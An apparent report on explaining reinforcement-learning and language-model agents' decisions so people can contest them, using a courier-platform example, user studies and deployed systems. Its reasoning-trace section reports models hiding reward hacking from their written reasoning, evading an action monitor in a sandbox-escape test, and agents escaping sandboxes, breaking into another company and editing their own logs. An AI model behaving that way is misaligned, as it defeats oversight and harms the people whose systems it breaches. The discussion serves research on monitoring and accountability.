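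The HIGHLIGHTS program monitors the agent over 50 games and keeps the five moments with the highest scores, each with the steps just before and after it. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new moment with the most similar one already in the summary, so that the five are not all alike.

VIPER weights its training states by the same gap, which for the courier agent is widest at four complaints and narrowest at one. The summary would therefore mostly show couriers with many complaints, whom hardly anyone would expect to get work. It would tend to leave out couriers with a single complaint, whose pauses are the closest decisions and probably the most worth disputing.

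Amir and Amir tested the summaries with three Pac-Man agents that had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. Participants watched summaries of two agents at a time and chose which one should play for them, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were about 12 times as high with HIGHLIGHTS as with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, perhaps because that agent took more risks early on. In a second experiment, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV further improved choices between the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

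In the second experiment, participants chose more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suspect that people who watch a short summary are unaware of what it leaves out. According to *I Don't Think So* (2021), summaries can also make two agents of very different ability look the same if the agents happen to act alike in the selected moments. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) found that people use different kinds of reasoning to reconstruct a policy in different contexts, and that summaries can work better when they match that reasoning.

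In a 2021 follow-up experiment, 133 people watched three agents play Pac-Man in clips chosen either at random or by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, with or without saliency maps laid over them. One agent was rewarded for the normal score, another only for eating power pills, and the third had an extra penalty for being caught by ghosts. Participants picked the objects that mattered most to each agent, described its strategy, and chose the better player from each pair.

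Without saliency maps, people who saw the HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips scored 2.5 on average for picking the right objects, compared with 1.5 for those who saw random clips. They also chose the better player more often. Adding the maps made no significant difference to either score, and most participants did not mention them when explaining their answers. In pilot tests, some people thought an agent was good because its map lit up many areas, which they took to mean that it considered more information, but the agent had not yet learned which information was important.

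### Counterfactuals, and finding out why an agent failed

Gajcin tested counterfactuals from RACCER, the method that searches for states the agent could reach. Participants saw situations from a simple grid game next to altered ones in which the agent would have acted differently, and answered questions about the agent. They understood it better than people who received counterfactuals from GANterfactual-RL. However, many of GANterfactual-RL's counterfactuals were false in the earlier tests, so the difference may be due more to false counterfactuals misleading people than to true ones helping them.

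Gajcin's second experiment was on *semifactuals*, which describe a change that would have made no difference. For the courier, a semifactual would be "Even with only one complaint, we would have paused you." Participants rated semifactuals highly, but the explanations had no significant effect on how well they understood the agent compared with a simpler method. A courier might still find this one useful, since it shows that getting one of two complaints withdrawn would not be enough.

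Even a true counterfactual may not help if it gives only one example. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared point counterfactuals, interval counterfactuals, a score for each input, and no explanation, using a model that makes single predictions. A point counterfactual gives one altered value, while an interval counterfactual gives a range. Only the intervals improved people's understanding significantly over no explanation. In the courier's case, "we would have offered you jobs at any risk below 23.5%" may therefore work better than "we would have offered you jobs at a risk of 20%", although nobody has tested this with an agent's decisions. People given intervals also showed more trust in the model, in a task where they could either accept its prediction or make their own.

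In the experiment closest to contesting a decision, participants had to work out what had gone wrong. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, showed 70 people videos of a simulated robot trying and failing to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed the robot's surroundings, for example by moving or blocking an object it needed. The control group saw the video and four still images. The other group also saw, next to each still, a generated picture of how the surroundings would have had to look for the robot to take the right action.

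Participants chose the cause from four objects and four descriptions of what had happened to them, so a random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. The extra pictures significantly improved people's understanding of why the robot failed. They also made the task less demanding and increased trust in the robot, even though both groups had watched it fail in every scenario. People may reasonably trust a machine more once they know when it will fail, but a platform could also use good explanations to win trust for a system that keeps making mistakes.

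### Teaching a policy through mistakes

*Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (Narayan, 2025) borrows a technique from mathematics lessons, in which pupils explain and correct a wrong answer. In the study, 39 people learned how two simulated robots chose their routes. One was a taxi that was penalised for driving through mud, and the other could save energy by riding a skateboard. Everyone watched the same demonstrations and then practised on new maps. The control group drew the route they expected the robot to take. A second group also explained their answer. The third group saw a wrong route, usually a common mistake from an earlier study, and explained and corrected the error. Everyone took a test straight afterwards, and 30 people returned for a second test 24 to 36 hours later.

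The results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses. The groups did not differ significantly in their test results, in how those results changed by the second test, or in how taxing they found the learning. The abstract nevertheless concludes that wrong examples and self-explanation help people remember a policy. Both groups that gave explanations improved slightly between the tests while the control group got worse, but differences this large in correct answers would often arise by chance (p = 0.59). With only 8 to 12 people per group at the second test, the experiment could also have missed a real benefit.

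This exercise trains the wrong skill for contesting decisions. Participants corrected each route until it matched the robot's policy, so a "wrong" route was one the robot would not take, but a courier has to notice when the agent's own choice is wrong. Of the 25 people who had to give reasons, 15 reasoned mainly about costs and rewards, and they tended to predict the robots better than most of the others. This may help with the design of explanations, as couriers may likewise find it natural to think about what the platform gains and loses.

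### People who feel they understand

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) asked 100 people to work out what a Pac-Man agent was trying to do. Each agent had one of four goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as fast as possible. Participants answered four questions with each type of explanation, and a guess had a 25% chance of being right.

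| What participants saw | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| A sentence about the agent's next action | 28.7% |
| A saliency map | 22.5% |

The reward forecasts helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to lose a life, because only its forecasts included negative rewards. With saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. This was a hard test for the maps and the sentences, which describe only the next action. But a courier who wants to object to the platform's priorities has to make the same kind of inference, working out the agent's goal from one decision.

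Participants were often highly overconfident. When they saw a sentence about the next action, more confident participants were right less often. For all four explanations, people's ratings of their own understanding did not correlate with their performance. Such ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation works, yet *CausalXRL* (2026) still assesses its explanations by asking people whether they agree with statements such as "The explanations helped you understand what the agents were doing." A regulator who surveyed couriers in this way could approve explanations that the couriers had misunderstood.

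### What the experiments measured and what the law asks

Under *Dun & Bradstreet*, people should understand a decision about themselves well enough to contest it. Most of the experiments instead tested whether participants could predict an agent's next move, identify its goal or choose the better of two agents. In *From Actions to Words* (2025), participants had to match a written or video summary to the correct one of three agents. *xSRL* (2024) asked 270 people questions about safe and unsafe agents, including why an agent had chosen an action.

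Being able to predict an agent's decisions helps a courier show that an error they have found in their record affected a decision, but a courier who can predict every pause may still not notice the error. Tests of prediction would therefore be more useful to lawyers if participants had to predict the decisions in altered versions of their own case instead of what an agent does in the next clip of a game.

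A court learns very little from whether people find an explanation satisfying, because a false explanation can satisfy them too. Trust can even be a misleading measure, because the courier ought to trust the platform less if an explanation reveals a mistake. So although Madumal and colleagues' causal explanations failed to increase trust, that does not count against the explanations.

The participants also had little at stake. Most watched a game, and they could lose no more than a bonus of a few cents per question. A courier who has lost a week's pay might read an explanation more carefully, or might be too upset or busy to read it properly. These experiments don't show which is more common. The settings were also simple. Gajcin and colleagues note that before their own work on bike-sharing, researchers had applied counterfactuals for agents only in environments such as grid worlds and Atari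 games.

None of these experiments tested whether people can spot and challenge a wrong decision about themselves. Singh and colleagues came closest, but their participants knew that the robot had failed and chose the cause from a list. A courier doesn't know whether the pause was a mistake and has no list of possible reasons. The eight people who noticed the fault in Anderson and colleagues' agent had no such help, but the fault was in the agent's estimates, and they had no decision to overturn.

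### An experiment on contesting decisions

A suitable experiment would put participants in the courier's position. They would do small paid jobs on a simulated platform for several weeks, and an agent would decide who got work. Participants would lose real money when they were paused, but they would keep a guaranteed minimum. The researchers would plant errors in some decisions, such as a complaint about someone else or a greatly exaggerated risk of losing a client. The other decisions would be correct under the platform's rules.

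The experiment would randomly assign participants to three groups. The first would get no explanation, and the second would get a counterfactual along with the data and the forecast the agent used. The third would get a fluent, reassuring text with nothing they could check, to test Wasserman Rozen and colleagues' concern that a convincing explanation makes people accept decisions they ought to challenge. Participants could then accept the decision or challenge it and state their grounds. They would pay a small fee to challenge, refunded if they succeeded, to discourage them from challenging every decision. A reviewer who did not know which explanation a participant had received would decide each case.

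The researchers would have to count challenges to correct decisions as well as to wrong ones. These invented figures show why:

| Explanation | Wrong decisions challenged | Correct decisions challenged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Reassuring text | 20 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Data, forecast and counterfactual | 70 of 100 | 15 of 100 |

Only the last explanation helps people tell wrong decisions from correct ones. The reassuring text halves the number of challenges without helping people do this, though a platform might present the drop as a sign of trust. The researchers should also check the reasons people give for their challenges, since a courier who challenges a wrong decision for an irrelevant reason will probably lose.

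Such an experiment would need more people than most of those above. If each person faced one wrong decision, it would need nearly 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of wrong decisions that people challenge. Madumal and colleagues had 30 per group, and Narayan had 12 to 14.

Some of the agent's errors should come early in a sequence of decisions. For example, the agent could send a participant on late routes in week one, then pause that participant in week four because of the complaints that followed. If people who receive a summary of all four weeks object to the routes, but those who receive only the reason for the last step do not, that would be strong evidence that an explanation has to cover the whole sequence.

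Objections to the platform's values are harder to score because there is no planted error to compare them with. For example, a participant might argue that the agent should take a courier's lost earnings into account. The researchers could still count how many participants raise this point and compare how often they do so with and without an explanation that lists what the agent was rewarded for.

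## Experiments on agents that explain themselves in words

If the platform's agent is a large language model, the platform can easily produce a fluent text that gives the courier nothing to check. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, in a text called a *reasoning trace* or chain of thought. When the agent pauses a courier, the trace might read: "The courier has two recent complaints. Another bad delivery could cost us the client, so I will pause them this week." The platform could paste that into a letter with little effort. But the letter would explain the decision only if the trace describes what the model actually did, and researchers have found ways to test this.

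### Where a reasoning trace comes from

A language model fits the same description as the courier agent. Its state is the text so far, and its action is to add the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers first train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to reward good results, such as correct answers, working programs or responses that people prefer. If the reward depends only on the result, the model's written reasoning has to help it reach that result but need not accurately describe how it did so.

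The trace influences the action because the model takes in its own earlier text when it chooses each new token. But the model also takes in the courier's file directly. If the file records that the courier works part-time, that fact can lead the model to choose a pause, and even be what decides the case, without being mentioned in the trace.

### Planting a hint

The standard test gives the model a reason that the researchers know about:

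1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C, or hidden data that mark C as correct.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the hint.

If 200 answers switch and 50 of their traces mention the hint, the rate is 25%. Model outputs are partly random, so some answers would have switched by chance, and careful researchers correct for this.

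Chen and colleagues (2025) report the best-known early result in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. The researchers also trained a model on questions where the hint pointed to a wrong answer and the scoring rewarded that answer. The model learned to use this loophole in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six versions of the experiment, it mentioned the loophole in fewer than 2% of its reasoning traces.

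Those two models are now old, and results for one model don't carry over to another. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used 498 questions to test how 12 models whose weights anyone can download responded to six kinds of hint. Young concluded that the rate varies with a model's design, its training and the kind of hint. According to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026), the rate also depends on where and how the model receives the hint. A platform therefore can't rely on a published figure to show that its own agent's traces are accurate.

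The platform could run the test itself. Suppose it takes the files of 500 full-time couriers and changes only "full-time" to "part-time" in each. If the agent now pauses 40 couriers it had previously offered jobs, and 10 of its explanations for those decisions mention working hours, the other 30 omit the fact that made the difference. The platform would have to run each file several times to separate the effect of the hours from chance.

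*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that the hint test is too harsh because a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a hint might lead a model to look for arguments in favour of C. If it finds a sound argument that settles the answer, every step in the trace is real, and the trace omits only why the model looked there. This is a fair defence of the trace as a record of reasoning. It helps a controller much less, because the law requires an explanation to name the data used. If a courier's working hours influenced a decision the way the hint did, the explanation would have to name them.

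The courier may not see the trace anyway, because a platform might send only the model's final answer with a short reason. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examines differences between what open-weight models acknowledge in their traces and in their final answers. Testing the traces therefore doesn't show that the letter to the courier is accurate, so the platform should test whichever text it sends.

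### Models that need to write less

Traces are more dependable when the model can't do the task without them. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which a model had to solve a hard science question while making its reasoning appear to be about another science. A second model read the reasoning and judged whether it contained any of the real subject. The Gemini models of the time struggled to fool the second model, presumably because they needed the written steps to get the answer.

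Newer models can do far more without writing out their reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this by asking models to solve mathematics problems with no written working. The Chinese technology site iFeng Tech (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. In the institute's own paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

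Deciding whether to pause a courier is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem. With two complaints, the small agent only has to compare 1 with 10. A current model could do this without writing a trace, so the METR result is no reason to trust the trace of such a decision. Traces may be better evidence on long and difficult tasks, such as planning routes for a whole city.

Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving things out of their reasoning when told to, according to iFeng Tech's report on the institute's tests. They still found this hard to sustain when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, but a trace about one courier would be far shorter. The institute tested models under explicit instructions and gives no figure for how often they omit things in ordinary use. But the platform writes the agent's instructions, so it could tell the model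 never to mention working hours, and the resulting trace would look like any other. An authority that inspects a trace should therefore ask for the instructions as well.

A model may be able to control the content of its reasoning without anyone noticing when it is released. Cheng (2026) points out in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Gemini 3.1 Pro does this better than any other current model, but the benchmark that measures it didn't exist when Google released the model.

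These changes seem to follow from the way developers improve models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models that predict text better also reason better without writing. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. The researchers call their measures of both abilities imperfect, but they expect reasoning traces to become harder to monitor as models grow more capable. At Anthropic, Lindsey (2026) also reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. A platform that has tested its traces would have to test them again after switching to a newer model.

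### Penalising what the trace mentions

Suppose a platform discovers that its language-model agent treats part-time couriers worse, and that the agent's traces mention the couriers' hours. The platform could penalise such traces in training. Say that a decision normally earns a reward of 10, that using the courier's hours raises it to 13, and that mentioning them now lowers the reward by 5.

| Does the decision use the hours? | Does the trace mention them? | Reward |
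|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 13 − 5 = 8 |
| No | No | 10 |
| Yes | No | 13 |

The platform wanted the second row, but training favours the third because it earns the highest reward. The penalty depends only on the text, so the model can avoid it by changing either its decisions or its words, and changing its words doesn't reduce its reward.

Something close to this happened at Google. In October 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the task properly, had accidentally covered the model's written reasoning too. Cheng quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features typical of hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The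 share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the traces would have concluded that the model was improving. If the number of shortcuts grew by the same 26%, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 out of 100 to about 46 out of 126. The model still mentioned most shortcuts, so the traces lost less information than the 61% fall in vocabulary suggests.

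Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards rather than planning it as an experiment. Still, the result agrees with the earlier *CoT Monitoring* (2025), in which OpenAI researchers found that a mild penalty based on the traces could make a model behave better, but that with stronger training the model learned to keep cheating without writing down its intentions. Google gives its own result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

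For commercial reasons, a platform might reward its agent for explanations that couriers accept or that lawyers consider safe. Either reward would favour text that avoids objections, whether or not the decisions improve. If the platform wants to use traces as evidence, it should not reward them for style or tone, and it should have a separate system write the letter. It should also record what it rewarded in training, because readers can't tell from a trace whether the agent was trained to sound acceptable.

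### What traces are still good for

Even so, a reasoning trace has advantages that the methods for other agents lack. Anyone can read it. The model produces it at the time of the decision, so the platform can log it with the action and doesn't have to reconstruct a reason months later. It can also include considerations that no designer anticipated, whereas reward decomposition is limited to the parts that the designer named.

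Traces often do reveal the cause. In the 2025 experiments at OpenAI, a second language model looked for cheating by o3-mini on programming tasks, and it caught far more when it could read the reasoning than when it saw only the actions and results. Even a weaker model could do this checking. In a simulation from the AI Security Institute's latest tests, models tried to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can do, while a monitor checked only their actions, not their reasoning. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of rounds in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try.

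Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, describe reasoning traces as a useful but fragile opportunity to monitor AI. They acknowledge that monitoring the traces will miss some misbehaviour, and they ask developers to consider how each design decision affects what people can learn from them. O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue from a legal perspective that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

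An incident in July 2026 showed both the value and the limits of traces. Agents running a security benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, outside investigators relied mainly on about 1,300 logged transcripts of the agents' reasoning, without which they would have had little idea why the agents acted as they did. But the agents had looked for ways to edit or delete their transcripts, and had altered parts of roughly 7% of those the investigators evaluated. The investigators also couldn't rerun the main model, because it was no longer available.

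For a delivery platform, this means the agent must not be able to write to its own log. If the platform rents the model from a supplier, it also needs a contract that requires the supplier to keep providing access to the version that made a decision for at least as long as couriers can complain about it.

With that access, the platform can treat the trace as a claim to check, using it to decide what to test first and relying on repeated runs for evidence. Suppose the trace lists two complaints as the reason for a pause. The platform runs the courier's file 20 times with the complaints and 20 times without them. If the model orders a pause in 19 of the runs with the complaints and 2 of those without, the complaints clearly mattered. The platform then changes facts that aren't in the trace, such as the courier's hours or name, to look for reasons missing from it. This takes perhaps a hundred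 runs, which is practical for a disputed decision.

### Turning an agent's record into sentences

A separate system can also write the explanation. Terra, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy*, built one for ordinary agents that act on numbers. A user can ask, for example, when the agent will take a certain action. The system works as follows:

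1. A language model translates the question into a database query, which retrieves the relevant states and actions from the agent's record.
2. The program turns each number into a level, such as "low" or "high".
3. It groups similar states and keeps the combinations that occur most often.
4. A fixed template turns these into a sentence, such as "complaints are high and rating is low".
5. The program converts the sentences back into rules and measures how often the rules choose the same action as the agent.

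The last step matters most because a person who reads "the agent pauses couriers when complaints are high" will assume that a courier with many complaints gets paused. Terra and colleagues turn that assumption into a rule and test it against the record. They also count how many conditions appear under more than one action, and how many states no condition covers. Few other methods that produce text include such a check.

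The researchers also tried having three language models write the sentences, but the models left out some of the information and made errors in presenting it. So the system uses a template to write the sentences and a language model only to interpret the question. This division of work also makes sense for legal explanations, where accuracy and completeness matter more than fluency.

The remaining errors come mostly from simplification. If the program puts all paused couriers in one group and keeps only the most common 70%, it can drop those with exactly one complaint, which is the same error as in the surrogate rule "pause at two complaints". The choice of levels also matters, and Terra and colleagues can set the boundary between "low" and "high" with a small decision tree that searches for the point where the agent's actions change. For complaints, the tree would find the right boundary,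 between none and one.

The researchers tested the system in three public environments and on a telecommunications task, and report that the rules performed satisfactorily on certain tasks. They suggest that the rules could replace the agent on those tasks. Until that happens, the rules are a surrogate model of the agent in words, and the platform has to check each one against the case of the courier who asked for an explanation.

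### Translating a model's internal activity

A trace can omit what influenced a model, so some researchers try to read the network directly. As a language model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers called activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for translating these numbers into sentences.

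The method starts with two copies of the model. The first learns to turn an activation into text. The second receives only that text and learns to rebuild the original activation. Both copies get a higher reward the closer the rebuilt activation is to the original. The idea is that if the second copy can recover the activation from the text, the text must contain much of the activation's information. Applied to the courier's file, the method might produce "considering whether this client will leave" at the point where the model is about to order a pause.

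Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives evidence that the translations reveal information a reasoning trace leaves out. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the translations contained signs that the model had recognised the situation as a test, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. In real conversations, such signs appeared less than 1% of the time, so the method doesn't find them everywhere.

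In another experiment, researchers trained a small Claude model to have a hidden motive that produced dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. Automated auditors then tried to work out the motive. They succeeded only 12% to 15% of the time with the translations, but less than 3% of the time with other tools.

The translations can also be wrong. Anthropic found that they sometimes include details absent from the text the model was processing, such as a phrase about a white jacket. If a translation gave the courier a third complaint, anyone could check that against the file, but it would be harder to check a claim that the model had been considering the client. Part of the problem is that the reward measures how well the second copy rebuilds the numbers, not whether the text is true. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many translations and tries to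 confirm them by other methods.

A correct translation may still mislead a courier about why they were paused, because a model may represent a fact without using it in the decision. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the method can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the model could infer it from the context. A similar translation would alarm a courier. As with a trace, the platform would have to change the fact and run the model again to find out whether it affected the decision.

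The method generates hundreds of tokens for every activation, which is too much for continuous monitoring of every decision on a platform. It is more practical for explaining an individual decision, since one courier's dispute might involve only a few activations. The platform needs access to the model's internals, which it will have with an open model but probably not with one it rents.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported Anthropic's assessment that turning internal activity into text is proving workable. The company already runs monitors based on such tools, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. A legal explanation needs to be even more reliable than a monitor, because an engineer can investigate and dismiss a false alarm, while a courier who is given a false reason has no way to tell that it is false.

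### Tracing a response to people's preferences

The methods so far look for the reason for a decision in the model's inputs or internal activity, but the reason can also lie in the model's training. Developers often show people two responses to the same request and ask which is better. They train a reward model on these choices to predict which responses people will prefer, then use its scores as the reward when training the language model. If people consistently preferred responses that protected clients over responses that gave couriers another chance, the agent may have learned to do the same.

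Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback to Improve Alignment*, try to identify which of these choices lie behind a particular response. The reward model represents each response as a list of numbers, φ, called its features, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. Each recorded choice has a feature difference d, the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The method looks for a small set of choices whose differences average out to the response in question:

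φ = w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …, where the weights w are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1

Many sets may satisfy this equation, so the method starts with the closest choice and adds others until the equation holds. If no combination matches φ exactly, it uses the nearest point that a combination can reach.

Suppose the reward model gives politeness a weight of 2 and protecting the client a weight of 5. The response that recommends a pause has the features (0.4, 0.6), so its reward is 0.8 + 3 = 3.8. In one recorded choice, the preferred response was more polite, with a feature difference of (1, 0) and a reward of 2. In another, it protected the client better, with a difference of (0, 1) and a reward of 5. Combining the two differences with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 gives the recommendation's features, (0.4, 0.6), and combining their rewards the same way gives its reward, 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8. The platform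 could say that the recommendation resembles choices in which people put the client first.

The sum measures only resemblance, because it would be the same whether or not those two choices influenced training. Liu and colleagues then make the reward model unlearn the choices they found, retrain the language model, and report that its responses improve. But this doesn't prove that the choices caused the bad response, because unlearning trains the reward model to disagree with them. The response is a weighted average of those choices, so its reward has to fall too, even if the original cause was something else. A better test would leave the choices out, train a new reward model from scratch, and check whether the response still scored highly.

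For a courier, the method has a narrower use than a trace or a counterfactual. It describes how the model acquired its priorities but not how it used the courier's record, so it couldn't be the whole explanation. It could support an objection to those priorities. A courier who learned that the people comparing responses had never seen one that considered lost earnings could complain specifically about how the platform trained its agent.

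## Deployed systems: court cases, fines and what people were told

The ride-hailing companies Lyft and Uber use reinforcement learning to help match drivers with passengers. In 2020, Greece used it to choose which arriving travellers to test for COVID-19. Courts and regulators have ruled on automated decisions by Uber, its competitor Ola and the credit agency SCHUFA, and on what those companies have to explain.

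### How Lyft matches drivers and riders

Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting ride requests and the available drivers into a batch and decides who picks up whom. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) show in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* why the nearest driver doesn't always get the ride. In their example, driver A is 3 minutes from the first rider and 10 from the second, while driver B is 2 minutes from the first and 5 from the second. Sending B to the first rider leaves A with the second, for a total of 12 minutes. Sending A to the first rider and B to the second reduces the total to 8 minutes.

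Lyft's program gives every possible pairing of a driver and a request a weight, then picks the set of pairings with the highest total weight. Since 2021, reinforcement learning has set the weights. The model treats each driver as an agent. The state is the driver's location, the time, and local supply and demand. The action is to serve a request or stay idle, and the reward is the fare, or 0 for idling.

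The value function V estimates what an average driver in that state will earn over the next few hours. If one driver starts in Oakland at 7 am and earns $300, and another starts there and earns $150, the value of Oakland at 7 am is $225. The weight of a pairing is then

r + (1 − p) × (γᵈ × V(s′) − V(s))

Here r is the expected fare, p the chance of a cancellation, d the length of the trip, s the driver's current state and s′ the state at the destination. A trip to a busy district is worth more than its fare because the driver will probably find work there.

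After each match, and after every four seconds a driver spends idle, the program adjusts V slightly towards the observed outcome, so the agent changes continually. In Miami, its values rose above the previous week's during the week of New Year's Eve, when drivers were scarce, and later fell back.

Azagirre and colleagues used a weighted sum of factors such as map zone, time of day and vehicle type for V. They decided against a neural network because deep learning was "not transparent enough" to run such a critical system in real time. They chose the weighted sum for Lyft's own sake, but it would also let Lyft tell a driver who asked for an explanation which factors were used and exactly how much each contributed.

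Lyft tested the system by switching it on and off across whole regions for weeks, partly at random. Splitting the drivers into two groups would not have worked, because both groups would have competed for the same riders. With the system on, the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver fell by 13%, and rider cancellations fell by 3%. Lyft estimated the extra revenue at more than $30 million a year. The team writes that drivers gained too, but its table of results has no figure for their pay. The paper explains the method to other engineers and doesn't mention explaining matches to drivers.

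According to Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance*, a post on its engineering blog, the company uses a neural network to estimate the value of a driver's time and place. Its matching program uses that estimate in over 400 cities, and Uber retrains the network weekly. In Uber's tests, drivers' earnings rose by an average of 0.52%, or about €2 on a week's pay of €400. Some drivers could still have earned less. If all drivers started with the same pay, for example, the average would be the same if 90 in 100 gained 2% and the other 10 lost 12.8%.

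### Is a match a significant decision?

*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Recital 71 of the GDPR gives recruitment without human intervention and automatic refusal of online credit as examples of decisions significant enough for Article 22. A missed ride that costs a driver a few dollars seems trivial by comparison.

But the same system allocates all the work a driver gets through the app. It acts every four seconds, so in an hour without a ride it makes 900 decisions to leave the driver waiting. Over a month, those decisions and the matches made in between largely determine the driver's earnings. Their combined effect therefore matters more than any single decision, as it did when the courier got fewer jobs each week.

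Article 22 can apply even if a platform doesn't profile its drivers. Lyft's value function describes an average driver in a given place, so two drivers with the same kind of car on the same corner have the same value. This is a fair reason to doubt that Lyft is profiling anyone, but a driver's location is still personal data, and the program uses it to decide whether that driver works. Lyft's paper concerns North America, where the GDPR would not normally apply, but the same system in Paris would probably fall under Article 22.

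### Eva and the Greek border

Greece's system, called Eva, ran at all 40 of the country's entry points from 6 August to 1 November 2020. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, describe how it worked. (Hamsa Bastani, the first author, is not the Bastani who developed VIPER.) Travellers filled in a form before arrival, and Eva chose whom to test:

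1. Once a week, the program sorted travellers into types. A type was usually a country, but a region with unusually many infections became a type of its own.
2. Every day, it estimated the infection rate for each type from about two weeks of test results.
3. It gave each type a score that rose with the estimated infection rate and with the uncertainty of the estimate.
4. It assigned a test to the type with the highest score, reduced that type's uncertainty as if the result were already known, and repeated this until it ran out of tests or travellers.

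The estimates in step 2 also used data from similar countries, because a few tests can't give a reliable rate for a rare infection. Suppose similar countries average 2 infections per 1,000 travellers, and Eva gives that average the weight of 200 tests. If 1 of 100 travellers from a region tests positive, the raw rate is 1%, but the estimate is (0.4 + 1) / (200 + 100), or about 0.47%. With 50 positives in 5,000 tests, the raw rate is still 1%, but the estimate rises to 0.97%.

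This is a *bandit* problem, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which an action affects what the system learns but not which situation comes next. Eva's state was its estimates and their uncertainty, its actions were the numbers of tests for each type at each entry point, and its reward was the number of infected travellers found.

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. It found an estimated 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies based on each country's published cases, deaths or positive tests would have. Greece never ran those alternatives, so Bastani and colleagues reweighted Eva's results to estimate what they would have found. This method is sound, but it is not a direct comparison.

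Officials received good explanations through their dashboards, which showed each type's estimated infection rate with its margin of error. This let them see why Eva assigned tests to places that didn't look dangerous. The team also rejected a common method that explores by random draws, partly because its choices would have been harder to explain.

Travellers learned much less. *Does tourism affect the long term course of COVID-19 pandemic* reports that they received a QR code, which border staff used to send them for a test or let them in. Kritikos (2020), writing for the European Parliament's research service, warned at the time that such forms raised questions of transparency and accountability.

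Some public information about Eva may also have been wrong. The Greek site Knowledge Bridges wrote that the algorithm combined test results with public data on each region's epidemic. But Bastani and colleagues describe a system that based its daily estimates on tests at the border, and they found public data almost useless for predicting infection among travellers. The site may have been describing an earlier version. If it wasn't, a traveller who relied on it to challenge a decision would have disputed figures that Eva barely used.

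It is a close question whether Eva's choices fell under Article 22. Nobody reviewed them, since the allocation of tests was "entirely algorithmic". Selected travellers had to take a test and were supposed to self-isolate for 24 to 48 hours while the laboratory processed it. *A Data Driven Reopening*, published by USC Marshall, the business school where two of the designers worked, stresses that these travellers were usually on their way within 24 hours. That is a small burden compared with losing a loan. But two days is more than a quarter of a week's holiday, and for an infected traveller, selection led to quarantine. The better argument for applying Article 22 may be that the effect was legal, if the state required one person but not the next to take a test before entry.

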